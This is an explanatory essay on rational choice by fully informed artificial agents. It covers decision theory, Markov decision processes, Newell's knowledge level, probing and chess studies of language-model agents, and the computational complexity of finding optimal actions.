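# Does a fully informed artificial agent choose rationally?

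## What complete information is and what rational choice then requires

In economics, philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in a situation and selects an action in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a chess program, and a language model that reads a description of a room and outputs a robot's next move. Theories of rational choice are about which action an agent ought to select. Much of their difficulty comes from ignorance, since the agent may not know what the weather will do or which cards an opponent holds. An agent that knows everything relevant about its situation need only pick the best option available, but an artificial agent with this knowledge can still choose badly by the standard of its own goals. To explain such a failure, we first have to establish what the agent knew, and "everything relevant" can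 mean several things.

### Complete information, perfect information and full observability

A player can be uncertain about the structure of a game or about its play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes uncertainty about structure as uncertainty about who else is involved, which actions they have and what payoff each player gets from each outcome. A game has complete information if every player knows all of this. Uncertainty about play concerns the moves already made, and a game has perfect information if every player sees all earlier moves.

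A sealed-bid auction for a painting lacks complete information because no bidder knows what the painting is worth to the others. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Both know every rule and payoff, so the information is complete, but neither sees the other's coin before choosing, so it is imperfect. The game is the same if they choose an hour apart in separate rooms. Chess, Go and Nim (in which players take turns removing objects from heaps) have both complete and perfect information. An auction with open bidding has perfect but incomplete information, since everyone hears each bid but nobody knows the others' valuations. The distinction depends partly on how a game is modelled. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that all uncertainty about a game's structure reduces to uncertainty about payoffs.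 For instance, an action that a player may or may not have can be modelled as an action that may carry a ruinous payoff.

In artificial intelligence, full observability means that an agent sees the true current state of its environment before each action. A warehouse robot with an accurate live map has it. A driver in a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein does not. He must leave the highway at the second exit to get home (payoff 4). The first exit leads to disaster (payoff 0), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). He knows all this, but he cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he plans before setting out, and we leave aside plans that involve tossing a coin, he does best to drive past both exits, for a payoff of 1. Once he reaches an exit, he may reason that it is equally likely to be either one, so that turning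 off is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and abandon the plan. If he could see which exit he was at, he would pass the first and turn off at the second, for a payoff of 4. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that plan and action cannot conflict in this way for players who remember their own past moves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the theorem, a plan is optimal for such players exactly when each choice in it is optimal at the point where it comes up.

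The driver has complete information but cannot fully observe the present state. A beginner at chess may be in the opposite position, seeing every piece but not knowing how a knight moves. A fully informed agent knows the rules, the payoffs, the moves so far and the present state, but may still not know how a die will land or what an opponent will do next.

### Choosing well by one's own goals

Information alone doesn't determine which choice is rational; the agent also needs a goal. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes instrumental rationality as taking the appropriate means to one's ends, whatever they are. For example, a program that aims to lose at chess as fast as possible serves that goal by giving away its queen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this kind of account as minimal because it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs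 are reasonable.

The orthodox rule for an instrumentally rational agent under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. The utility U(o) of an outcome o is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability on the supposition that the agent chooses A:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

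The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella.

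Suppose now that the walker knows it will stay dry. Each act then has one possible outcome, with probability 1, so the sum reduces to EU(A) = U(o), where o is the outcome that A brings about. Maximizing expected utility now means taking the action with the best outcome, so the walker should leave the umbrella at home, which has a utility of 10, against 5 for taking it.

Certainty also simplifies the utilities, because only their order matters. The encyclopedia article reruns the umbrella example with utilities of 4, 2 and 8 in place of 5, 0 and 10. The order of the outcomes is unchanged, but with a 0.6 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the better choice switches from taking it to leaving it. Under uncertainty, then, the choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another. If the agent knows it won't rain, leaving the umbrella is better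 with either set of utilities. An observer judging a choice made under certainty therefore needs to know how the agent ranks the outcomes, but not its attitude to risk.

An action is optimal if no available alternative beats it by the agent's goals, given the facts. Regret measures how far an action falls short of that:

regret(A) = (value of the best available action) − (value of A).

Regret is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. On the dry day, the walker who carries the umbrella has a regret of 5 on the first scale and 4 on the second. Whether regret is zero depends only on the ranking, but its size depends on the scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant gives a function that expected utility theorists usually treat as equivalent. The multiplication changes every regret by the same factor, so regrets can be compared within one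 task on a fixed scale, but comparisons across tasks with different scales mean little.

### Choices in sequence

Most tasks take more than one action, and an early action often matters mainly for what it makes possible later. The usual model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states s that the environment can be in; a set of actions a available to the agent in each state; transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward r(s, a, s′), a number that the agent receives for each transition. The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and can equal 1 when the task is sure to end. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability to each action.

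"Markov" means that each state contains everything about the past that affects the future. In chess, the positions of the pieces are not enough, because a king that has moved and returned to its square can no longer castle, so the state must also record whether the king has moved. An agent that sees the current state and knows the transition probabilities and rewards has all the information there is about the task, and a log of earlier moves would add nothing to it.

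Write V(s) for the largest expected total that any policy can achieve from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ], summed over all next states s′.

In words, the value of a state, V(s), is the expected reward from the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The same sum for a particular action is that action's value, Q(s, a), which assumes optimal play afterwards. The regret of an action is therefore V(s) − Q(s, a). The lecture notes *MDP Basics* give the central theorem, which is that the equation has exactly one solution and that any policy that always takes an action with the highest value under that solution is optimal. A deterministic optimal policy always exists. An agent with the correct values can therefore act optimally over the whole task by looking only one step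 ahead. Computing those values is the hard part, and it is far from feasible for large problems.

### A corridor with a key

In a small problem, one can work out the rational choice by hand. Four cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 2 and can move left or right. Cell 1 contains a key, which the agent picks up on entering. The goal is cell 4, and a locked door between cells 3 and 4 opens only if the agent has the key. Every move subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, including a move into a wall or the locked door, which leaves the agent where it was. Entering cell 4 adds 10 and ends the task. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), every move has a certain outcome, and the agent knows all of this.

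A state here consists of the agent's cell and whether it has the key. The calculation runs backwards from the goal. In cell 3 with the key, moving right earns 10 − 1 = 9. In cell 2 with the key, the agent's best move is to cell 3, which gives 9 − 1 = 8, and in cell 1 with the key it gets 8 − 1 = 7. In cell 2 without the key, moving left takes the agent to cell 1, where it gets the key, so that state is worth 7 − 1 = 6. In cell 3 without the key, the agent has to go back to cell 2 first, so that state is worth 6 − 1 = 5.

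| State | Value of left | Value of right | Optimal action | Regret of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, key | 6 | 7 | right | 1 |
| Cell 2, key | 6 | 8 | right | 2 |
| Cell 3, key | 7 | 9 | right | 2 |
| Cell 2, no key | 6 | 4 | left | 2 |
| Cell 3, no key | 5 | 4 | left | 1 |

At the start, the optimal action is to move left, away from the goal. Moving right has a regret of 2, because it wastes one step out and one back. The immediate rewards don't show this difference, since both moves lose 1 point. Regrets add up over a run. An agent that goes right (regret 2), pushes twice against the locked door (regret 1 each time) and then plays optimally needs eight moves and ends with 2 points, 4 fewer than the 6 it could have had.

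Whether a choice is a mistake depends on the goal as well as the facts. If γ were 0, so that only the next reward counted, left and right would both be worth −1 at the start, and neither would be a mistake.

### Why full information makes a clean test

The walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain takes the umbrella, and then it stays dry all day. The choice was right given the evidence but wrong by 5 units given the facts. Anyone who criticizes the walker must first decide which standard to use, and a defender can always answer that the walker could not have known. There are also more than these two standards because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probabilities in the formula may stand for the agent's own degrees of belief, for objective chances, or for the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

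When the agent has the facts as its evidence, the dispute disappears, because the action that is best given the facts is also best given the evidence. An agent that moves right from cell 2 knew where the key was, so its error must have come from something it did, or failed to do, with that information. An experimenter can therefore rule out ignorance, the most common rival explanation of a bad choice.

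The argument needs two qualifications. When chance affects the outcome, a fully informed agent knows the odds but not the result, so losing a good bet is not an error, and the test has to compare expected values. When there are other players, an agent with complete information about the game may still not know what they will do, which the literature on games treats as a separate source of uncertainty. Deterministic tasks for a single agent, like the corridor, avoid both problems. In any task, the experimenter has to know the agent's goal, and the agent has to have consistent goals.

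### Newell's principle of rationality

One might expect a fully informed agent to do the right thing, since it is not ignorant of its situation. The computer scientist Allen Newell turned that expectation into a law of behaviour in *The Knowledge Level*, his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982. He proposed that one can describe an intelligent system purely by its goals, possible actions and knowledge, without any account of its internal data structures and processes. At this "knowledge level", a single principle governs what the system does: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

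The principle is weaker than expected utility maximization, since it contains no notion of a best action. In the corridor, moving right first also leads to the goal, two moves later than necessary, so the bare principle permits it. Newell added auxiliary principles to narrow the choice. Under these, all actions that reach a goal are equally acceptable, but an agent with two goals prefers actions that serve both. An agent that also had a general goal of saving effort would therefore move left. Further additions introduce preferences among goals and expected values. Newell thought that no extension covers every case. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which a beautiful rival, and must signal one of them to her lover. She has all the information, but it does not determine what she does, because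 her goals conflict. Decision theorists can avoid the gap by assuming a complete ranking of all outcomes. Newell objected that such a ranking directly specifies the choices that knowledge of the environment was supposed to explain.

Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. One of his examples is the question of why someone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 wrote 5. Under his definition, either the person did not know it after all, or the description in terms of knowledge has broken down and one must look at the underlying mechanism. A bad choice by a well-informed agent therefore never refutes the principle. Newell accepted this difficulty and called the knowledge level an approximation, often a poor one.

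### Knowing the facts and knowing what follows

The approximation is poorest on inference, which matters most for a fully informed agent. On Newell's account, an agent that knows a set of statements also knows everything that one can infer from them. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, and the standard logic of knowledge includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that, in this logic, an agent knows a statement p if p is true in every possible world compatible with its information. If q follows logically from p, then q is also true in all those worlds, so the agent knows q too. In the corridor, "left is optimal at the start" follows from the rules, so an agent of this ideal kind would know it as soon as it learned the rules, without calculating anything.

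Real agents do not see everything that follows from what they know. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the approach, warned that a person who knows p may fail to see that it entails q, particularly when the two are complicated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives the counterexample of a difficult theorem of logic, which follows from any proposition, and so from whatever a person knows, yet most people have never grasped it. Newell discusses a puzzle that illustrates the same failure. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. They cannot, because opposite corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. The solver has all the relevant information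 from the start, but one who tries out arrangements one by one could go on for a very long time without noticing this.

Logicians have responded in several ways. Hintikka later allowed that an agent may treat as possible some worlds that contain hidden contradictions. Awareness logic separates implicit knowledge, which includes all consequences, from explicit knowledge, which covers only the statements the agent is also aware of. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as balancing how far a model idealizes its agents against the logical abilities it grants them. For the study of choice, the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge is probably the most useful of these. A fully informed agent always knows implicitly which action is optimal, but it knows this explicitly only if it derives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on the awareness approach,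 an agent can't be held responsible for answering questions from its implicit knowledge alone. A fully informed agent therefore can't excuse a bad choice by a lack of information, but it may still have the excuse that it lacked the time or the means to work out what its information implied.

Deriving the consequences is only one of the steps between information and action. An agent in the corridor must first represent the situation correctly, and one that has read the description may still lose track of which cell holds the key. It must work out where each move leads, including that the door will stay shut. It must rank the outcomes, which requires a settled preference between arriving in four moves and arriving in six. It must apply a decision rule that fits its goal; always stepping to the cell nearest the goal fails here. Having judged that left is best, it must output "left". It must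 then carry out the plan, which means turning round once it has the key and walking three cells without losing its place.

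## Whether the agent correctly represents the situation it is shown

A conventional program, such as a chess engine, receives the state of its environment as variables, one for each cell or square, but a language model has to infer the layout from text.

The model first splits the text into tokens, chunks of one or more characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these numbers, called activations, and at each layer a token can take in information from the tokens before it. In a grid 15 cells wide, written out row by row, the cell to the agent's right is the next token, but the cell below it comes about 15 tokens later. The prompt gives the contents of both cells but doesn't state that the latter cell is directly below the agent.

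A chess prompt can contain a fact, or directly imply it, without the model having that fact in a form that helps it choose a move. The usual notation for a position, FEN, describes each row of the board with a string such as r3k2r, which means a black rook, three empty squares, the black king, two empty squares and another black rook. To see what the first rook attacks along its column, a reader has to find the same square in the strings for the other rows, and the model's tokens may not line up with the squares.

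### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. They run the model on many known situations, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each record with a fact about the situation, such as whether a certain cell is a wall. They train the probe to predict the label from the activations, then test it on new situations. If it does well, the activations carry the information. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it can compute little itself. A probe with a hidden layer can find more, but it may be computing something that the model never does.

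Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A car's mileage counter carries information about the wear on its tyres, but winding back the counter doesn't change the tyres. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check that the behaviour changes to match. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a model they had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal representation of the board affected its predictions.

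### An agent in a fully visible maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and activations of an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before each move, the agent saw the whole grid as text, with one token per cell. It then moved up, down, left or right towards a goal square. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells and six wall densities, from 0 (an open floor) to 1 (a maze with no circular paths). For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. They used A*, a standard planning algorithm, to find the optimal actions. They deliberately let the agent see the whole grid. When they hid parts of it, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger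 model, retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends.

The share of optimal actions fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 84.1% at side 11 and 78.7% at side 15. It fell further as density increased, from 100% on open floors to 87.3% at density 0.6 and 66.6% in full mazes. These figures alone don't show whether the errors came from misreading the maze or from poor planning, because a large maze is harder both to read and to plan through. On open floors, any step closer to the goal is optimal, and the agent made essentially no mistakes, so it must at least have known the direction of the goal.

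The researchers also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of their measures changed significantly, so they concluded that incidental features of the layout did not drive the agent's behaviour. The test could miss some biases, though. If the original grids had no preferred direction, an agent that read rows better than columns would do worse on some transposed grids and better on others, and the differences would cancel out.

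To find internal evidence, the researchers recorded activations at three tokens just before the model began its reasoning trace and three just after it finished. Probes used these activations to classify the cell at a given pair of coordinates as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid. With activations from before reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7%, on grids with sides of 11 cells, where a linear probe scored 39.1%. The probe with a hidden layer found most agents and goals but also mislabelled neighbouring cells as agent or goal, and it identified walls less well. Its best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

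The accuracy of this decoded map dropped from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. A second probe, which predicted the agent's next ten moves, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it (guessing would give 25%). The probe was better at predicting the first five moves together when it used activations from before reasoning, though it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout and the longer plan towards the immediate choice.

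If the model's map is inaccurate, some moves that are wrong on the real grid may be right on that map. The researchers tested this by computing the optimal actions on each decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map. They infer that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than from a lack of goal-directedness, which is the extent to which an agent uses its capabilities to reach a goal.

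The figure is probably too high. On open ground, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so many wrong moves will count as optimal on a faulty map by chance. The decoded map also matched the agent's behaviour less well than the real grid did, with 82.5% of the agent's moves optimal on the map and about 87% on the grid. The map matched better than the grid when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but more candidates give an action more chances to count as optimal. On open floors, where the agent made no mistakes, 5.4% of its moves were wrong on the decoded map, so the model evidently had more exact information than the probe recovered.

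That information may have been in the grid tokens, which the probe did not read but the model can access at every step. Results from activation patching also suggest this. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing a single layer at the tokens after the prompt had no effect. The agent's choices shifted only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. The probes therefore show that the model encodes a rough map, but not that it uses the map to choose.

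### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also built grids with a key and a locked door, similar to a two-dimensional version of the corridor. When the door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its actions were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still collected it in 17% of runs. On average, 97.2% of its actions were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal ones went towards the key.

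In a third layout, two routes to the goal were equally short, and the key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This suggests an attraction to the key, but taking that route isn't a mistake in itself, because both routes have a regret of zero. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference is about four runs and could easily be chance.

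The agent may have misread the situation. The instructions explained the symbols for both keys and doors, so if the agent had only a vague picture of the walls, it may have supposed that a door lay ahead. Fetching the key would then be a sensible precaution based on a false belief. Alternatively, the agent may have recognised that there was no door and fetched the key anyway, as if that were part of the task. The researchers lean towards this second explanation. They conjecture that the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association.

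The runs with two routes can't distinguish between these explanations, since an agent that believed there might be a locked door would also prefer the route with the key. A better test would state in the prompt that the grid contains no doors, or replace the key with an object not associated with locked doors. If the agent still detoured for the key after being told there were no doors, a false belief about doors would be a much less likely cause. Until someone runs such tests, a misplaced goal is a plausible guess.

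### Illegal moves in chess

In chess, researchers can use an agent's moves to check how it represents the position, without access to its activations. An agent that attempts an illegal move has usually got the position or the rules wrong. A legal move is weaker evidence that the agent has them right, because the same move may also be legal on a mistaken version of the board.

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random. On every turn a model could ask for the board, ask for the legal moves, or move. It lost the game if it gave three invalid replies to the same request or used ten exchanges without moving. Models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games for these reasons, and reasoning models lost 24.4%. These figures are a poor measure of how well the models read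 the board, because the models could ask for the legal moves and because replies in the wrong format also counted as invalid.

The researchers also presented the same position in different ways. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, scored 73.3% when the board was drawn in chess symbols and 95.0% when it was given in FEN, counting a draw as half a win. The model's play therefore depended on how the text expressed the position. Grok 3 Mini, also at its low setting, scored about the same with both formats (61.7% with symbols and 63.3% with FEN).

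Putting the legal moves directly in the prompt raised o4-mini to 93.3% and Grok 3 Mini to 68.3%. When the models had no access to the list, Grok 3 Mini fell to 36.7%, but o4-mini scored 86.7%, higher than when it could ask for the list. It may have had more trouble handling the requests than identifying legal moves. With 30 games per setting, however, differences of about ten points could be due to chance.

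*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could read a chess board separately from whether they could choose a move. Models were first asked to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every piece correctly and found 96.7% of the legal moves, and GPT-4.1 scored 98.0% and 92.1%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 36.0% and 18.8%. The researchers then asked for a move in each of 1,000 positions without supplying the legal moves. Gemini chose a legal move in only 85.5% of them and GPT-4.1 in 71.6%. A model can apparently answer a direct question about a square and still fail to apply that knowledge when it picks a move.

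Supplying the legal moves raised these two figures to 99.4% and 97.5%, but it did not always make the moves better. The share of GPT-4.1's moves that the chess engine Stockfish ranked among the three best fell from 29.3% without the list to 25.9% with it. The share for o3, the strongest model in the study, fell from 62.0% to 58.7%. Some weaker players improved, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 18.2% to 26.1%.

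In a "blindfold" version, the models received only the moves played so far. Those moves completely determine the position, but the player has to rebuild the board from them. Without a list of legal moves, the share of legal choices fell from 82.5% to 44.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 98.0% to 86.9% for o3. GPT-4.1 stayed at about 72%. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move, as if guessing, and did not reconstruct the board.

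A larger tournament shows when in a game the errors occur. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) gave models available in February 2026 the FEN and all earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. Gemini 3 Pro Preview needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, typically only 10% to 20% came early. The paper attributes this partly to memorized openings, which would let a model play legal moves without a reliable grasp of the board. One common error was leaving the king in check.

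### Chess strength in late 2026

The strongest models now rarely attempt an illegal move. On 15 November 2026, the online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* listed Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, as the top language model, with a rating of 2243 and 99.8% of its moves legal at the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996, with 99.5% of moves legal, and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867, with 98.2% legal, both at their high settings. Gemini's rating is based on only 13 games and has a 95% interval from 2038 to 2449. For comparison, Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, was rated 1628. No language model had beaten it in the 2025 ChessArena games.

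Different studies use different rating scales. The ratings of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, show how much the scales differ.

| Source and date | Basis of the scale | o3 | Highest-rated language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, September 2025 | New players start at 1500 | 1948 | o3, 1948 |
| Kolasani and colleagues, December 2025 | An engine with estimated Chess.com ratings | 758 (low setting) | o3 (low setting), 758 |
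| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, models of February 2026 | The weakest model has 0 | 1009 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 1325 |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, 15 November 2026 | Programs with known Lichess ratings | 1334 | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium setting), 2243 |

A high rate of legal moves also doesn't guarantee strong play. On the November 2026 leaderboard, GPT-5 at its medium setting had a legal-move rate of 100.0% over 22 games, slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon's, but its rating was 1085, more than 1,100 points below Gemini's. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a September 2023 model with no reasoning trace, was rated higher than GPT-5, at 1643. A model can evidently read the board well enough to follow the rules and still fail to work out where its moves lead.

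## The cost of working out which action is best

An agent that understands its situation correctly still has to work out which action is best, and that can take far more computation than learning the facts did. Suppose someone has n wooden blocks of known heights and wants to stack them all in two towers as equal in height as possible, a task researchers have also used to test language models. Each block can go in either tower, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements, but swapping the towers makes no difference, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct splits, including the one that leaves a tower empty. That is 16 splits for five blocks and about 550 billion for forty.

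Suppose the five blocks are 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 cm tall. A natural method is to take them from tallest to shortest and put each on whichever tower is shorter at the time. The 8 and the 7 start separate towers. The 6 then goes on the 7 and the 5 on the 8, which makes both towers 13 cm tall, and adding the 4 leaves them at 17 and 13. But the builder could have made two towers of 15 cm, with 8 + 7 in one and 6 + 5 + 4 in the other. If the builder loses a point for each centimetre of difference, the method has a regret of 4, even though the builder knew every height.

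With five blocks, the builder can check all 16 splits. A computer that checks a billion splits a second would need about nine minutes for forty blocks and about 20 trillion years for a hundred.

These counts overstate the difficulty, because a good method doesn't look at every split. In 1974, Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published a method that avoids most of them. It divides the forty blocks into two groups of twenty, each with about a million subsets. It lists the total height of each subset, sorts the two lists, and finds one entry from each that together come closest to half the height of all forty blocks. This takes about two million sums instead of 550 billion, but the work still doubles with every two extra blocks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI's models found, includes an algorithm for the closely related subset sum problem. Its running time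 is still exponential, growing as 2 to the power 0.49n for n numbers, compared with roughly 2 to the power 0.5n for Horowitz and Sahni's method.

The difficulty also depends on how large the numbers are. If every block's height is a whole number of centimetres up to 20, the left tower can have at most 801 heights, from 0 to 800. A program can then solve the problem easily by adding the blocks one at a time and keeping a list of the heights the tower can reach. If the blocks' heights have twenty digits, that list can grow to hundreds of billions of entries.

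### How the cost grows

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. A method that takes n³ steps runs in polynomial time, and doubling the input multiplies its work by 8. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, one extra item doubles the work. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. "Is there a split with a difference of at most 1 cm?" is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed split by adding up two columns. Nobody has yet proved whether P and NP are the same class.

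A "no" is harder to establish, and so is the claim that an answer is the best one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, they established that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. A traveller who took it in 2003 would have had zero regret without knowing it, but could have known by June that the regret was at most 69 units. An agent can therefore choose optimally without being able to show it, and can sometimes put an upper limit on its regret without finding the optimum.

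The table gives the main complexity results for choosing actions. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take, and EXPTIME contains the problems that can be solved in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Problem | Complexity | What follows |
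|---|---|---|
| A decision process written out state by state | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough |
| Whether two towers can come within a given difference | NP-complete | No polynomial method unless P = NP |
| Whether a compactly described task has a plan, with certain outcomes | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as everything in NP |
| The same with chance outcomes and no limit on the plan's length | EXPTIME-complete | No polynomial method exists |
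| Whether a player can force a win in chess on an n × n board | EXPTIME-complete | No polynomial method exists |

Tom Bylander proved the third result in 1994, and Michael Littman proved the fourth in 1997. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein published the last in 1981. The two EXPTIME results don't depend on the open question about P and NP, because theorists have proved that some problems in EXPTIME lie outside P.

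The difference between the first row and the two planning rows comes from how one measures the size of the input. In the corridor from the first section, one key gave five states that mattered. Suppose a larger building has forty keys, and the agent may or may not hold each one. The description needs only one extra line per key, but each cell has over a trillion possible combinations of keys. A method whose work is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the description. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) makes this point about its own positive results, which hold only when every state has been listed. Real agents usually get the short description, as in chess, where the rules fit on a few pages but nobody could write out every position.

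Completeness results describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows as those cases get larger. Other cases can be easier. For example, if each of the forty keys opens the next door along a straight passage, the agent can collect them in order. Ordinary 8 × 8 chess is a single finite game, so the EXPTIME result doesn't strictly apply to it, but the result is a reason not to expect a general shortcut.

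### A decision process as a linear program

When someone has listed the states, linear programming can find the best policy. A linear program asks for the numbers that make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. The Bellman equation isn't linear, because it takes a maximum over actions, but one inequality per action can replace the maximum:

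minimize Σ V(s), summed over all states s,

subject to V(s) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ] for every state s and action a.

The inequalities require each state's number to be at least as large as what any action there would bring. Numbers that satisfy them all can't be lower than the true values, so minimizing their sum gives exactly the true values. In each state, the agent then takes an action whose inequality holds with equality. Littman and colleagues write the program for costs instead of rewards, which reverses the inequalities.

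The corridor has no discounting, but the same construction works because every wasted move loses a point. Its five states and two actions give ten inequalities. In the two for cell 2 without the key, V must be at least the value of cell 1 with the key, minus 1, and at least the value of cell 3 without the key, minus 1. The smallest numbers that satisfy all ten are the values from the earlier backward calculation.

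Programmers often prefer value iteration, which computes the best total for one step ahead, then two, then three, and so on. Littman and colleagues give a three-state example where this is slow to reach the right answer. The agent can lose 1 point on every step from the next one onwards, or take a single larger loss now. With γ = 0.99, the endless losses total 99 and the single loss is 98.01, so the single loss is better. Value iteration that starts from zero counts only the losses within the steps it has looked ahead, so it ranks the wrong action first for more than 450 rounds. With γ = 0.9999, the losses are 9,999 and about 9,998, and it ranks the wrong action first for more than 90,000 rounds. A fully informed agent that stops before then will choose wrongly, though it loses only about one extra point.

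The problem is also hard to divide among many processors. It is P-complete, so if parallel computing could speed it up dramatically, it could do the same for every problem in P, which most computer scientists think unlikely. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, each of which works largely in parallel. It therefore probably can't, in general, solve large decision processes with chance outcomes unless it writes out intermediate steps.

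### The linear programming result of November 2026

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's method performs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. Such a method is weakly polynomial. In a strongly polynomial method, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Stephen Smale included the question of whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial method in his list of problems for the mathematicians of the 21st century. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November 2026.

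Littman and colleagues had pointed out that such an algorithm would also apply to decision processes. A discounted process that is written out in full can now be solved in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on γ or on how precisely the probabilities are specified. This is new for processes that involve chance. When every outcome is certain, each inequality contains at most two unknowns, as in the corridor, and strongly polynomial methods for that case have existed since the 1980s. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two non-zero entries* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2023) extended them to all linear programs of that form. A chance event with many possible results puts many unknowns into one inequality, so processes with such events needed the general algorithm.

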